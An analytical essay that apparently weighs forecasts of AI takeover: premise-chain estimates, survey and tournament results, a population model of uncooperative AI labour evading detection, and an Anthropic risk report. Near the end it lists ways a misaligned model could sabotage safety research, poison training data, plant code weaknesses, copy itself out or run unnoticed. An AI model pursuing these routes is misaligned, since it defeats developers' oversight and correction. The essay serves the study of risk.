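- Success: the attempt works, and people cannot reverse it.

This is close to how *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) regroups Carlsmith's premises, under preconditions, misalignment, power-seeking and consequences. An estimate of the chance of takeover can omit the premise about incentives, because companies are already building such systems. It can also omit the premise about catastrophe, because a takeover counts even if the resulting world is tolerable.

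For the product of the four probabilities to reach 50 percent, their geometric mean must be 0.5^(1/4), or about 84 percent. Several combinations give the same product.

| Ability | Misalignment | Attempt | Success | Takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 84 percent | 84 percent | 84 percent | 84 percent | 50 percent |
| 75 percent | 75 percent | 94 percent | 94 percent | 50 percent |
| 55 percent | 97 percent | 97 percent | 97 percent | 50 percent |
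| 36 percent | 100 percent | 100 percent | 100 percent | 36 percent |

High values for Attempt and Success are less extreme than they look, because they assume that the models are already able and misaligned. If "able to overpower human institutions" means that the models would probably win, Success is close to certain by definition. Most of the doubt is then about Ability and Misalignment, which no earlier assumption makes more likely. The last row uses the 36 percent chance of superintelligence within 13 months that Christiano's figures imply, so its total cannot exceed 36 percent even if every other premise is certain.

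Carlsmith's questions about Difficulty, Harm and Disempowerment together correspond roughly to Misalignment, Attempt and Success. Multiplying the answers to those three questions gives 10 percent with Carlsmith's values, 0.7 percent with the superforecasters' and 81 percent with Soares's. With Carlsmith's values, even a next generation that was certain to be capable enough would have only about a 10 percent chance of taking over. With Soares's, a 50 percent chance of takeover would require at least a 62 percent chance that the next generation was capable enough. Multiplying Soares's 81 percent by the 36 percent above gives 29 percent.

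The two sets of conditions match only loosely, which can make the values either too low or too high. An APS system may be much too weak to overpower a government, so the low values for Disempowerment partly reflect doubt about ability and would presumably rise if ability were certain. Soares's 95 percent values for Harm and Disempowerment cover everything that all AI systems might do until 2070, whereas a single generation can act only while it is in use. Even allowing for these differences, a 50 percent chance for the next generation requires roughly Soares's pessimism about control and a shorter timeline than Christiano's.

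### Whether long chains give answers that are too low

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. He gave Trump at most a 50 percent chance at each, or less than 2 percent overall. The Arbital encyclopedia entry *Multiple stage fallacy* uses this forecast to explain an objection to such estimates from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a MIRI researcher who has long warned about AI. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's numbers implied a 25 percent chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put it at 75 percent.

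Yudkowsky's main point is that a candidate who has won four contests against expectations is probably stronger than the forecaster believed, so his chances in later contests should rise steeply. Forecasters know this in principle but don't adjust enough when they only imagine the victories. They also tend to give middling probabilities, so a sceptic can push the final probability as low as he likes by adding stages. Some stages may also be unnecessary. Silver had listed a convention fight as a final stage, but Trump won enough delegates that it never took place. Yudkowsky concluded that nobody should reason this way at all.

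Soares applied the objection to Carlsmith directly. Someone who tries to be reasonably uncertain about each of n premises will end up with a probability near 1 in 2^n, which is 1.6 percent for six premises and 12.5 percent for three. Carlsmith's estimate of 5 percent lies between these, and Soares suspected that it mostly reflected the format of multiplying premises.

The multiplication rule is a theorem, so any error must be in the numbers people put into it or in premises that aren't necessary. Carlsmith had anticipated the worry. In an appendix to his report, he reduced the argument to three premises, gave them 65, 35 and 20 percent, and again got about 5 percent. The match is weaker evidence than it looks, since he admitted that he was used to thinking in terms of the six premises. His better reply is that some claims do need many things to be true, and forecasting such a claim in one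 step can hide how much it requires. For example, anyone estimating the chance that a man will be struck by lightning while a shark is eating him, shortly after he wins the lottery, ought to multiply.

Splitting the question into more steps lowered Soares's estimate, and those in a survey by Bates, by between a tenth and a quarter. Soares's numbers come to 77 percent with three premises and 69 percent with six. Bates surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, using questions adapted from Carlsmith's and conditional on AGI being invented. On average, they put the chance of a catastrophe from out-of-control AGI at 23 percent when asked directly, while their average answers to the separate steps multiplied to 19 percent. Among the 14 who considered themselves at least marginally expert, the figures were 39 and 30 percent. The gap was larger for the superforecasters, whose overall estimate of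 1 percent was five times the product of their answers to the separate steps.

Part of each gap in the group results may come from multiplying the group's averages. People who are gloomy about one premise tend to be gloomy about the others, and the averages don't reflect that pattern. The product of the averages can therefore fall below the group's average overall estimate even if each person's estimates are consistent.

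The objection does have force against a careless reading of the 84 percent requirement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 30 percent chance of an intelligence explosion during the next generation. If it happens, Ability, Misalignment, Attempt and Success each have a probability of 95 percent, and if it doesn't, each has 20 percent. Considered separately, each has an overall probability of 42.5 percent, and multiplying those gives about 3 percent. The correct answer is

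0.3 × 0.95⁴ + 0.7 × 0.2⁴

which is about 25 percent. Someone who multiplied the separate figures would be wrong by a factor of more than seven. But correlation cannot lift the total much above the 30 percent chance of the explosion itself. To reach 50 percent, the explosion would need a probability of about 61 percent. The debate about stages thus comes back to whether one particular development is likely within about a year.

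### Many routes to disaster

Soares's more ambitious objection is that Carlsmith treated catastrophe as the outcome that needs explaining. *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, which Soares posted under his forum name, So8res (2022), put the chance of ruin in our lifetimes above 90 percent because, he argues, many things have to go right for humanity to survive. Somebody has to solve the technical problem in time. The company that builds the first AGI has to care about the problem, be able to tell real solutions from false ones, and keep its technology from leaking. Governments must not get in the way, and rivals have to be either far behind or very cautious.

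In his review of Carlsmith, he had shown how much the framing matters. Suppose humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy, and researchers take it seriously and are competent. Someone trying to be moderate might give these conditions probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 percent, which multiply to a 22.5 percent chance of survival. Moderate estimates therefore make survival look unlikely in this framing, although they made catastrophe look unlikely in Carlsmith's.

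Carlsmith found the example helpful but doubted that survival needs all three. Humanity might survive with less than 20 years, and a mediocre research community might solve an easy problem. Multiplying the probabilities assumes that every item on the list is necessary, and the probability of that is well below 100 percent.

Soares accepts that his conditions are correlated too. A civilisation competent enough to meet one of them would probably meet others, so the chance of survival is higher than the product. He is pessimistic largely because he judges that humanity is not competent, citing the US government's early handling of Covid-19. A commenter called titotal pointed out that Soares had also assumed, without listing it as a premise, that an early rogue AI would almost certainly defeat humanity. Rob Bensinger, who helped edit the essay, replied that human intelligence is a low bar, citing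 a Go program that surpassed 2,500 years of human play after about 72 hours of playing itself. But Go has fixed rules and needs no factories or soldiers, so the comparison is much better evidence about reasoning than about winning a war.

Listing more routes to takeover raises its probability only if the routes are real alternatives. If a model had five independent ways to take control, each with a 13 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be 1 − 0.87⁵, or about 50 percent. But every route requires a model that is both able and misaligned. If the chance of that is 30 percent, the chance of takeover cannot exceed 30 percent, even with a hundred routes. Having many routes therefore supports high values for Attempt and Success, but gives no reason to raise Ability or Misalignment.

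Soares's estimate also covers a lifetime, so it doesn't show how much of the risk comes from the next model. His main source of hope in the review was that there might be more time than he expected.

### Uncertainty about the inputs

Bates, whose background is in health economics, made the opposite criticism of the usual calculation. Bates argued that multiplying best guesses makes AI look more dangerous than it probably is, because it ignores how unsure people are of each guess. Bates's method comes from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why humans have seen no aliens. If a coin toss decided whether the universe has ten billion civilisations or only ours, the average would be five billion, but there would still be a 50 percent chance that we are alone.

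Bates applied this to the survey answers. A computer picked one respondent's answer to each question at random, multiplied the six answers, and repeated the process 5,000 times. Just over half of the results were below 3 percent, and about 5 percent were 50 percent or higher. Bates's headline figure was 1.6 percent, compared with 18.7 percent from multiplying the averages.

When probabilities are multiplied, one low answer reduces the product more than a high answer can make up for. Four answers of 60 percent and one of 10 percent multiply to 1.3 percent, and a sixth answer of 100 percent leaves that product unchanged. Long chains therefore produce many small results and a few very large ones.

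Suppose takeover depends on two premises, and a forecaster thinks the true probability of each is equally likely to be 10 or 90 percent. Her average for each is then 50 percent, and the product of the averages is 25 percent. If the two premises are independent, there are four equally likely cases.

| Premise A | Premise B | Chance of takeover |
|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 90 percent | 81 percent |
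| 90 percent | 10 percent | 9 percent |
| 10 percent | 90 percent | 9 percent |
| 10 percent | 10 percent | 1 percent |

The risk is 9 percent or less in three of the four cases, which illustrates Bates's point. But the average over the four is still 25 percent, and a forecaster who doesn't know which case is hers should use that average to bet on whether takeover happens. Bates's 1.6 percent is a different kind of average, the geometric mean of the odds, calculated by converting each result to odds, multiplying them all, taking the root and converting back. In this example it gives 12.5 percent. Forecasters have reasons to use it when they pool several people's opinions, but it understates the chance of an event when the results stand for different ways the world might be. Bates acknowledged that the ordinary average of the simulations was much higher and put more weight on the whole spread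 than on any summary figure.

Independent draws also combine views that few real people hold together, such as an optimist's view of alignment and a pessimist's view of containment. If the probabilities of premises A and B in the example are always both high or both low, only the cases with 81 percent and 1 percent remain, and the average rises to 41 percent. Carlsmith also tried sampling from ranges and noted that this method missed some correlations of this kind.

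About one in 20 of Bates's simulations gave a result of 50 percent or higher. Someone who gives an even chance is therefore claiming to know enough about the premises to rule out most of the lower results. Bates thought the most useful thing to find out was whether people could contain a misaligned system that had begun to gain power. The self-described experts also differed most from everyone else on this question, putting the chance of a complete loss of control at 76 percent, compared with 57 percent for the whole group.

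### Models that calculate a risk

Engineers who assess a nuclear power station also multiply conditional probabilities. They estimate how often a pipe breaks, how often the emergency cooling then fails to start, and so on through each layer of protection. Much of their data comes from records of real pipes and pumps. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) finds little empirical evidence of any kind for estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe. Experts rely on their best guesses instead, and Lohn recommends that policymakers also use ways of describing uncertainty that do not require probabilities.

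*AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, applies the Swiss cheese model from safety engineering to AI. In this model, an accident happens only if every layer of protection fails. Grossi's *What are the odds?* (2025) considers someone who has no information about any of the layers. If each of four layers has an even chance of failing, independently of the others, the chance of disaster is about 6 percent. Grossi argues that the probability is higher than this first guess because the layers are related. Very fast progress, for instance, would leave less time both to agree on a ban and to find a way of controlling the systems. Having no information about the layers therefore doesn't justify an estimate of either 6 or 50 percent.

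EleutherAI took a different approach in August 2026 and modelled loss of control as a contest that develops over time. Its model has separate pools of human, cooperative AI and uncooperative AI labour. The human pool starts large but matters less and less. Humans and cooperative systems build more cooperative systems and improve the monitoring that finds uncooperative behaviour so that developers can fix it. They also accidentally produce some uncooperative systems, which the researchers call leakage. Uncooperative systems produce more of their own kind and get better at evading detection.

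A much simpler calculation with invented numbers shows how such a contest can tip over. Let C be the amount of cooperative labour and U the amount of uncooperative labour. Each month C grows at a rate g, the uncooperative pool grows by itself at a net rate s after developers have fixed what they find, and leakage adds a fraction k of C:

next month's C = (1 + g) × C

next month's U = (1 + s) × U + k × C

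As long as s is smaller than g, the ratio of U to C settles at k / (g − s). Suppose cooperative labour grows by 10 percent a month and leakage is 1 percent.

| Monthly growth of uncooperative labour by itself | Share of all AI labour in the long run |
|---|---|
| 5 percent | 17 percent uncooperative |
| 7 percent | 25 percent uncooperative |
| 9 percent | 50 percent uncooperative |
| 10 percent or more | approaches 100 percent uncooperative |

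Going from 7 to 10 percent turns a lasting nuisance into a takeover. EleutherAI's researchers found similar sensitivity in their fuller model. With their best-guess inputs and no change in policy, about 25 percent of AI labour ends up uncooperative, and small changes to the inputs lead to a full takeover. The 25 percent is a share of the work that AI systems do, not a probability of takeover. To get a probability from the model, someone would have to say how likely each set of inputs is and count how often the result is a takeover. The researchers ran the model many times with inputs drawn from ranges they chose and got both good and bad futures. How often the bad ones occur depends on those ranges.

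The input that matters most, how fast uncooperative systems would spread by themselves, has the least evidence behind it. The researchers say these systems cannot yet sustain themselves without human help, so almost all of today's uncooperative behaviour comes from leakage. Nobody has therefore measured how fast they would spread, and s in the simple version is a guess. The researchers call what happens once the systems can sustain themselves the most important thing to understand. There is some public evidence for the leakage rate, but they describe it as very uncertain too.

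They defend simple models by pointing to epidemic curves and bank stress tests, which reduce complicated events to a few quantities and still help people make decisions. But early case counts show how fast an epidemic is spreading, while the equivalent process in AI has hardly begun. They also argue that a deceptive system can more easily distort the record of observed misbehaviour than change the underlying rates. That may be true, but people outside the system have to estimate the rates largely from that record.

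A model of this kind is still better than a chain of premises for testing claims about timing. Suppose uncooperative labour in the simple version grows by 15 percent a month, well past the tipping point. Starting from none, it makes up about 14 percent of all AI labour after 13 months and overtakes cooperative labour only after about 40 months. Humans could permanently lose control long before then, and much faster growth would make the overtaking happen sooner. But a forecaster who sees a 50 percent chance of takeover in the next model generation has to believe either in that much faster growth or in a single system that takes control without first outnumbering the others.

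Christiano's remark that there is no quantitative model to turn to is therefore slightly too strong, although no existing model can supply the number he was asked for. EleutherAI's researchers suggest replacing some of the guesses by having companies preserve old models and retest them whenever auditing tools improve. If better tools keep finding more misbehaviour in an unchanged model, today's audits are probably missing a lot in the newest models too. If successive tools stop finding anything new, developers have probably found most of what is there.

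## Surveys of researchers and forecasting tournaments

Christiano, Carlsmith and Soares each give their own judgement. Other researchers have pooled the judgements of hundreds or thousands of people. Pooling can cancel out errors that differ from person to person, but not an error that most of the group shares. AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs tournaments and panels in which experts and superforecasters make predictions, some of which it can later check.

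### The AI Impacts surveys

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) describe the third survey, run in autumn 2023, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They wrote to about 20,000 people who had recently published in six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 answered. Each respondent saw one of three randomly assigned versions of a question about extinction. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods gives the wordings.

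| What the question asked about | Median answer, 2023 |
|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5 percent |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems causing the same outcome | 10 percent |
| Future AI advances causing the same outcome within the next 100 years | 5 percent |

The wording about control comes closest to describing AI takeover. It also produced the highest median, which is odd, because any catastrophe that results from losing control of AI also results from advances in AI. Each person saw only one version, so no one contradicted themselves. But random groups of this size should hold similar views, so the wording probably raised the answers, perhaps by bringing a particular chain of events to mind.

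Answers about timing depended even more on wording. As a group, the respondents saw an even chance that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. They put the even chance that machines could do every occupation at 2116, although occupations consist of tasks. On the question about tasks, people asked to name a year for a given probability put the even chance 17 years away, while those asked to name a probability for a given year put it 34 years away. If phrasing alone can double a forecast, the difference between 5 and 10 percent for extinction means little.

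The 5 percent is a median, the middle answer when all the answers are sorted. The mean for the same wording was 16.2 percent. Five invented answers of 0, 2, 5, 15 and 60 percent have a similar median and mean, 5 and 16.4 percent. If the highest answer were 20 percent instead of 60, the mean would fall to 8.4 percent and the median would stay the same. A few very worried respondents can therefore raise the mean a lot, but the median doesn't reflect how worried they are.

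AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* gives the number of respondents in each round. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, has the fourth survey's main results.

| Survey | Respondents | Median for extinction or a similar outcome | Even chance that machines can do every task |
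|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 5 percent | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 5 percent | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 5 percent | 2047 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10 percent | 2042 |

The medians in the last three rows are for the general wording about AI advances. The 2016 figure comes from a slightly different question, about the chance that advanced AI turns out "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" in the long run. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* mentions that another research team got a median of 2 percent from a similar question.

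The median doubled between 2023 and 2024, but opinions may have changed much less. Respondents tend to give round numbers, so the median can jump from 5 to 10 percent once half of them answer 10 or more. In 2023, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave at least 10 percent, depending on the question's wording. In December 2024, 51 percent did so across the three wordings combined. The mean for the general wording rose by only about two points, to 18.3 percent.

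In the fourth survey, 26 percent of respondents gave a probability of 25 percent or more, so at most about a quarter can have given a 50 percent chance. Most respondents were answering a question with no deadline. Portfolio reports that 83 percent thought AI helping to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next 30 years, while 46 percent thought the same of powerful AI with badly set goals.

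### Who answers

About 10 percent of the people AI Impacts contacted for the fourth survey replied, down from 15 percent in 2023. By Portfolio's figures, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations, and about 760 people, fewer than 4 percent of those invited, put the risk at 10 percent or more. Most of the others did not reply, and they may be more worried than those who did, less worried, or just busy.

Some researchers decline to answer surveys because of their views. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 questions and declined to take part. He explained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of them came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". In an online discussion of the results, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a critic proposed inviting a random 4,000 people and paying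 them $100 each, about twice what AI Impacts had paid, so that more would answer. Christiano asked the critic how large the bias from non-response might be in numbers, which is hard to estimate without hearing from the people who did not answer.

AI Impacts can at least show that people who were already very worried about AI did not produce the result. Its invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress. Of the people who answered any question in 2023, 95 percent reached the last page, so few left when they saw the questions about extinction. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had a median estimate of 5 percent, the same as the whole group.

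If people who have hardly considered a question give the same answer as people who have, as in that last finding, the answer may owe little to expertise. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that many were highly skilled in machine learning but had limited exposure to the basic ideas of AI safety. Knowing how to train a model is relevant to predicting how fast AI will improve, but less obviously relevant to predicting whether governments would notice a rogue system in time.

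AI Impacts surveys a broad sample of researchers, but it finds them through publications, and the leading companies now publish less. Grace's team therefore thinks those companies' employees, who have the best view of the next generation, are probably underrepresented. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes a Palisade Research interview project that does reach such people, and in which Irving gave his figure of about half. But Palisade found them through its own contacts, and members of safety teams are overrepresented, so an average of their answers should not be taken as the industry's view.

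How much the choice of people matters is clear from groups that answered similar questions.

| Group | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | 5 percent | 16.2 percent |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | 10 percent | 18.3 percent |
| 59 people at a 2026 meeting on existential security, for the period before 2100 | 25 percent | 34 percent |
| Audience at a Harvard event on AI risk | between 40 and 60 percent | 50.5 percent |

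The Harvard audience's collective estimate comes close to 50 percent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives several reasons for the high answers. The audience had chosen to attend, AI had advanced for more than two years since the 2023 survey, and the organisers had added a note about "unimpeded" development to the question and offered ranges to choose from instead of an empty box. The question set no deadline, so even this group did not estimate a 50 percent chance for the next model generation.

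In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question. Their 10% estimate matches the researchers' latest median, but Kauk warns that the answers are not independent judgements and probably reflect the models' training data, including the expert polls. If so, the match does little to confirm the median, because the answers mostly repeat opinions already counted.

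### Answers in percent and answers in "1 in X"

Most people have little practice with very small probabilities. To test how much this matters, FRI's researchers gave members of the public examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked for the probability of extinction in the form "1 in X". AI Impacts reports that the answers were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than those people gave without this help. A reduction of that size would turn 5 percent, or 1 in 20, into roughly 1 in 20 million.

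The experiment shows that some people have no stable number in mind before someone asks for it. It does not show that people really believe the chance is 1 in 20 million. The examples may have pulled the answers down, just as a scale from 0 to 100 may pull them up, because people giving percentages tend to think of whole numbers. The researchers also changed the examples and the format together, so either could have caused most of the effect.

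Grace doubts that the problem seriously distorts AI researchers' answers. Someone who believes the risk is one in a million but feels obliged to write a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents gave 10 percent or more, and it would be strange if they meant those answers literally while others wrote 5 to mean a tiny probability. People who have thought a lot about the subject give similar or slightly higher figures. If the high figures came from unfamiliarity with small probabilities, she would expect further thought to lower them. As far as she knows, the effect has appeared only once.

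These are good reasons not to shrink the researchers' median by a factor of a million. They give less support to a public poll that reports a 5 or 10 percent risk of extinction, because poll respondents are much more like the people in the experiment. Respondents who answer 50 percent may also just mean that they have no idea. Pollsters would learn more by asking the question in two formats and checking whether the answers agree.

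### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

FRI designed its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to give participants time, opponents and a reason to be accurate, all of which a survey lacks. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports that 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part between June and October. They first made forecasts alone, then worked in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, then joined mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. FRI gave prizes for good written explanations.

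Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe and the chance that it would cause human extinction. A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within a five-year period, and FRI counted fewer than 5,000 survivors as extinction.

| Median forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01 percent | 0.73 percent | 2.13 percent |
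| AI catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35 percent | 5 percent | 12 percent |
| AI extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001 percent | 0.03 percent | 0.38 percent |
| AI extinction, AI experts | 0.02 percent | 1.1 percent | 3 percent |

After four months of argument, the experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was still eight times the superforecasters'. For extinction by 2030, the experts' median was 200 times the superforecasters', though both were tiny. The superforecasters doubted that AI could kill people in remote places, saw little incentive for it to try, and expected humans to defend themselves. The more worried participants pointed to engineered diseases, nuclear weapons, and AI systems that might improve themselves until they found other ways to kill people.

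Some of these arguments concern extinction rather than takeover. An AI system that controlled every government would have taken over even if it left a remote island alone. The tournament had no question about a takeover in which most people survived.

FRI also needed a way to reward forecasts for 2100 before that year arrived. It used reciprocal scoring, in which participants predict the other participants' forecasts and score higher the closer their predictions are. People who scored well tended to give lower risks. The five AI experts with the best scores had a median of 0.24 percent for extinction by 2100, compared with 3 percent for all the AI experts.

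This is some evidence for the low figures, because skill at reciprocal scoring goes with accuracy on short-range questions, but five people is a very small sample. Superforecasters got their advantage from predicting other superforecasters, and did no better than the experts at predicting experts. Hadshar suggests that this may be because superforecasters are a small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another. Their advantage may therefore reflect knowledge of one another's opinions rather than skill at predicting the future.

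Despite their low estimates, the superforecasters, like the experts, gave AI the largest share when asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among the dangers that might end humanity. When the sum was $50 billion and they were to suppose nobody else was spending anything, the superforecasters put nuclear weapons first.

### Why the two sides stayed apart

FRI followed the tournament with a smaller study of 22 people, some very worried about AI and others sceptical. The worried group put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 25 percent, and the sceptics at 0.1 percent. After roughly 50 to 100 hours on the subject, participants largely understood each other's arguments but had hardly changed their estimates.

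The researchers hoped to find a near-term event that would settle the disagreement, so they asked each side which developments by 2030 would change its mind, and by how much. The answer to the best single question they found would be expected to narrow the 25-point gap by only about one percentage point, partly because the sceptics considered the most alarming developments very unlikely.

One such development was for METR, the evaluation organisation, or a similar body to conclude that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down without human help. The sceptics gave this about a 1 percent chance of happening by 2030, and said it would raise their estimate from 0.1 to 1 percent. For their numbers to be consistent, their estimate x if it did not happen must satisfy

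0.01 × 1 percent + 0.99 × x = 0.1 percent

which makes x about 0.09 percent. They expected to go on believing nearly the same thing. In August 2026, EleutherAI's researchers still thought that uncooperative AI systems could not sustain themselves without people, so the sceptics do not seem to have lost this particular bet yet. If they did lose it, their own answers would commit them to a tenfold increase, and even then they would be at 1 percent.

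The two groups agreed on more than their headline figures suggest. Both gave roughly a 90 percent chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically important mental work. The worried group gave a 40 percent chance of a very bad outcome from AI within the next 1,000 years, and the sceptics gave 30 percent. Those outcomes included misuse by people and the loss of half the population, so the figures cover more than takeover. The sceptics mostly thought that any disaster would take much longer to arrive, not that AI is safe, and a claim about the next generation of models depends on that timing.

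FRI also found signs of a broader difference in outlook. Tournament participants who expected more danger from AI tended to expect more from other sources too. Someone who thinks governments and institutions usually cope with trouble will apply that belief to every question about AI, and reading a few hundred pages of argument about machine learning will probably not change it.

### How the forecasts have held up

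Some of the tournament's questions can now be scored, and on these both groups underestimated AI. FRI examined forecasts for three tests of AI ability and for the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The superforecasters had given that result a 2.3 percent chance of happening by then, and the experts 8.6 percent. Across the four questions, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of about 10 percent, and experts about 25 percent.

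AI researchers made similar mistakes in the 2023 survey. As a group, they thought it would be 22 years before AI could prove theorems fit for today's top mathematics journals. Three years later, AI systems produced the October 2026 surge of results that Christiano cites. Many of those results may not belong in a top journal, but it would be surprising if none of them did.

If the superforecasters' only mistake was to doubt that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070, their low estimate of extinction should rise by a factor of about four. In a survey after the tournament, those who replied gave a median of 0.225 percent for extinction by 2100, and 1 percent assuming that artificial general intelligence arrived by 2070. The AI experts' median rose from 2 to 6 percent on the same assumption.

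The right correction may be larger, because an arrival in 2027 would leave much less time to prepare than one in 2069, and the 1 percent covers both. The superforecasters could also be wrong about what happens after such systems exist. But the record so far is about how quickly AI passes tests, and it provides little evidence about whether a system that passed them would try to seize power or would succeed.

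The same limit applies to the high estimates. Fast progress supports a higher value for Ability, the premise that the next models could overpower human institutions, but does little to change the values for Misalignment, Attempt and Success. FRI also found no link between participants' accuracy on the questions that had come due and their beliefs about extinction, so following the better forecasters would not settle the dispute.

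This weakens the superforecasters' estimate for 2030 the most. That estimate, 0.0001 percent or one in a million, rested partly on the belief that AI would not get very far by then. The superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance to something that happened three years later, so they had less reason for such confidence than they thought. The estimates for 2100 depend less on the exact pace of AI progress, so the surprise weakens them less.

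### Newer panels and shorter periods

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes FRI's continuing monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, other experts and the general public about what AI will be able to do and how people will use it. According to Portfolio, the public expected less progress than the experts on 71 percent of the forecasts. The median expert expected much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do. Monthly surveys should show quickly whether a group keeps erring in the same direction, which a tournament that ended in 2022 cannot do.

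In late spring 2026, FRI asked about an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10 percent of the world's population. Like the tournament's questions, this one measures deaths rather than whether AI takes control. A Bloomberg article, published in Greek by Insider.gr, treats FRI's work as the best available attempt at an answer. It concludes that AI will probably not kill everyone but that the chances remain worryingly high.

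Few surveys cover a period as short as a few years. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports one that does, a Delphi study, in which experts answer in several rounds. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks and gave 18 of them more than a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if business went on as usual. These results sound far more alarming than the tournament's partly because a catastrophe here could mean a million deaths or financial losses of $100 billion, and one hurricane as costly as Katrina would reach the financial threshold.

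None of these surveys included a question about a single model generation, partly because the answers would go out of date so quickly. The results of the fourth AI Impacts survey appeared about 21 months after respondents answered it. OpenAI released GPT-5 in between, and GPT-6 Astra in the month the results appeared. By then, a question about "the next generation" would have referred to a model that was already old. Opinion may also have changed. In December 2024, 34 percent of respondents said they would feel most optimistic if AI developed more slowly than it was. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half the researchers wanted to slow or stop development at the frontier. The two surveys had different samples and questions, so the difference is only weak evidence that opinion changed.

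AI Impacts also keeps its survey wording nearly identical from one round to the next so that it can measure changes in opinion, but "the next generation" would mean a different model each time. The phrase poses a similar difficulty for forecasting tournaments, because organisers need a date on which to decide whether the event has happened.

The existing answers still limit what respondents can believe about the next generation, because a takeover in that generation cannot be more likely than a takeover at any time. If respondents count a takeover as permanent and severe disempowerment, a group whose median is 10 percent with no deadline cannot have a median of 50 percent for the next year or so. The 25 percent figure from the meeting on existential security also rules out 50 percent for that group, provided the next generation arrives before 2100.

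The 2023 respondents' views on timing imply a tighter limit. Together they gave a 10 percent chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2027. If a takeover required such machines, its probability by 2027 could be no higher than 10 percent. The respondents have since brought their dates forward, and they had badly underestimated progress in mathematics, so that limit is probably too low today.

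FRI's monthly panel could address this question more closely by asking for the chance of an AI takeover within the next 12 months. Asking repeatedly would test high answers fairly soon, since years without a takeover would be strong evidence against them. Those years would barely help distinguish a forecast of 0.1 percent from one of 0.01 percent, because they would be very likely under both.

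## What developers and evaluators report about a single generation of models

AI companies assess the danger of particular models, so their judgements are closer to the next-generation claim than a survey about the coming century. Anthropic publishes a system card with each new model, describing its capabilities, its behaviour in tests and its safeguards. The company has also published two Risk Reports, in February and August 2026, which cover all its models together, including some that it doesn't sell. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, called the risk of seriously harmful outcomes from misaligned actions by the company's models "very low". Three weeks later, the second Risk Report raised the rating to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) attributes the change to recent cybersecurity incidents.

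Both ratings are given in words, not probabilities. Nobody would call an even chance of takeover low, but a reader cannot tell whether Anthropic means one in a hundred or one in a million. The ratings also apply only to models that existed in the summer of 2026, so even if they are right, they don't establish how risky the next generation will be.

### How Anthropic arrives at "low"

The misalignment rating covers models that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that can act on their own and hide their actions at least moderately well. Anthropic counts Opus 5 among these models and considers it plausible that such a model could irreversibly and substantially raise the odds of a later global catastrophe. It lists eight ways this could happen. A model could do poor safety research in general, or sabotage particular projects. It could plant weaknesses in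 code for later misaligned models to use, or corrupt the data that developers train them on. It could copy itself to computers outside the company, or keep running unnoticed inside it. It could also interfere with research at other AI developers or with decisions in major governments.

Most of these would not look like a takeover as they happened. Anthropic would count the damage against the model that caused it, even if a successor later took control. The rating therefore covers more than the chance that the rated model itself takes over.

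Anthropic treats risk as expected harm, which it breaks down as

chance of misalignment × harm if it occurs × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

It considers this separately for known misalignment, unknown misalignment that would appear in a wide range of situations, and unknown misalignment that would appear only in particular ones. It then fills in the terms with words such as "low" and "somewhat likely". In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz accepts the formula as true by definition but does not know how anyone could calculate the sum. Even an exact figure for expected harm would not give the chance of a takeover, because a 1 percent chance of a million deaths and a 0.001 percent chance of a billion deaths both come to 10,000 expected deaths.

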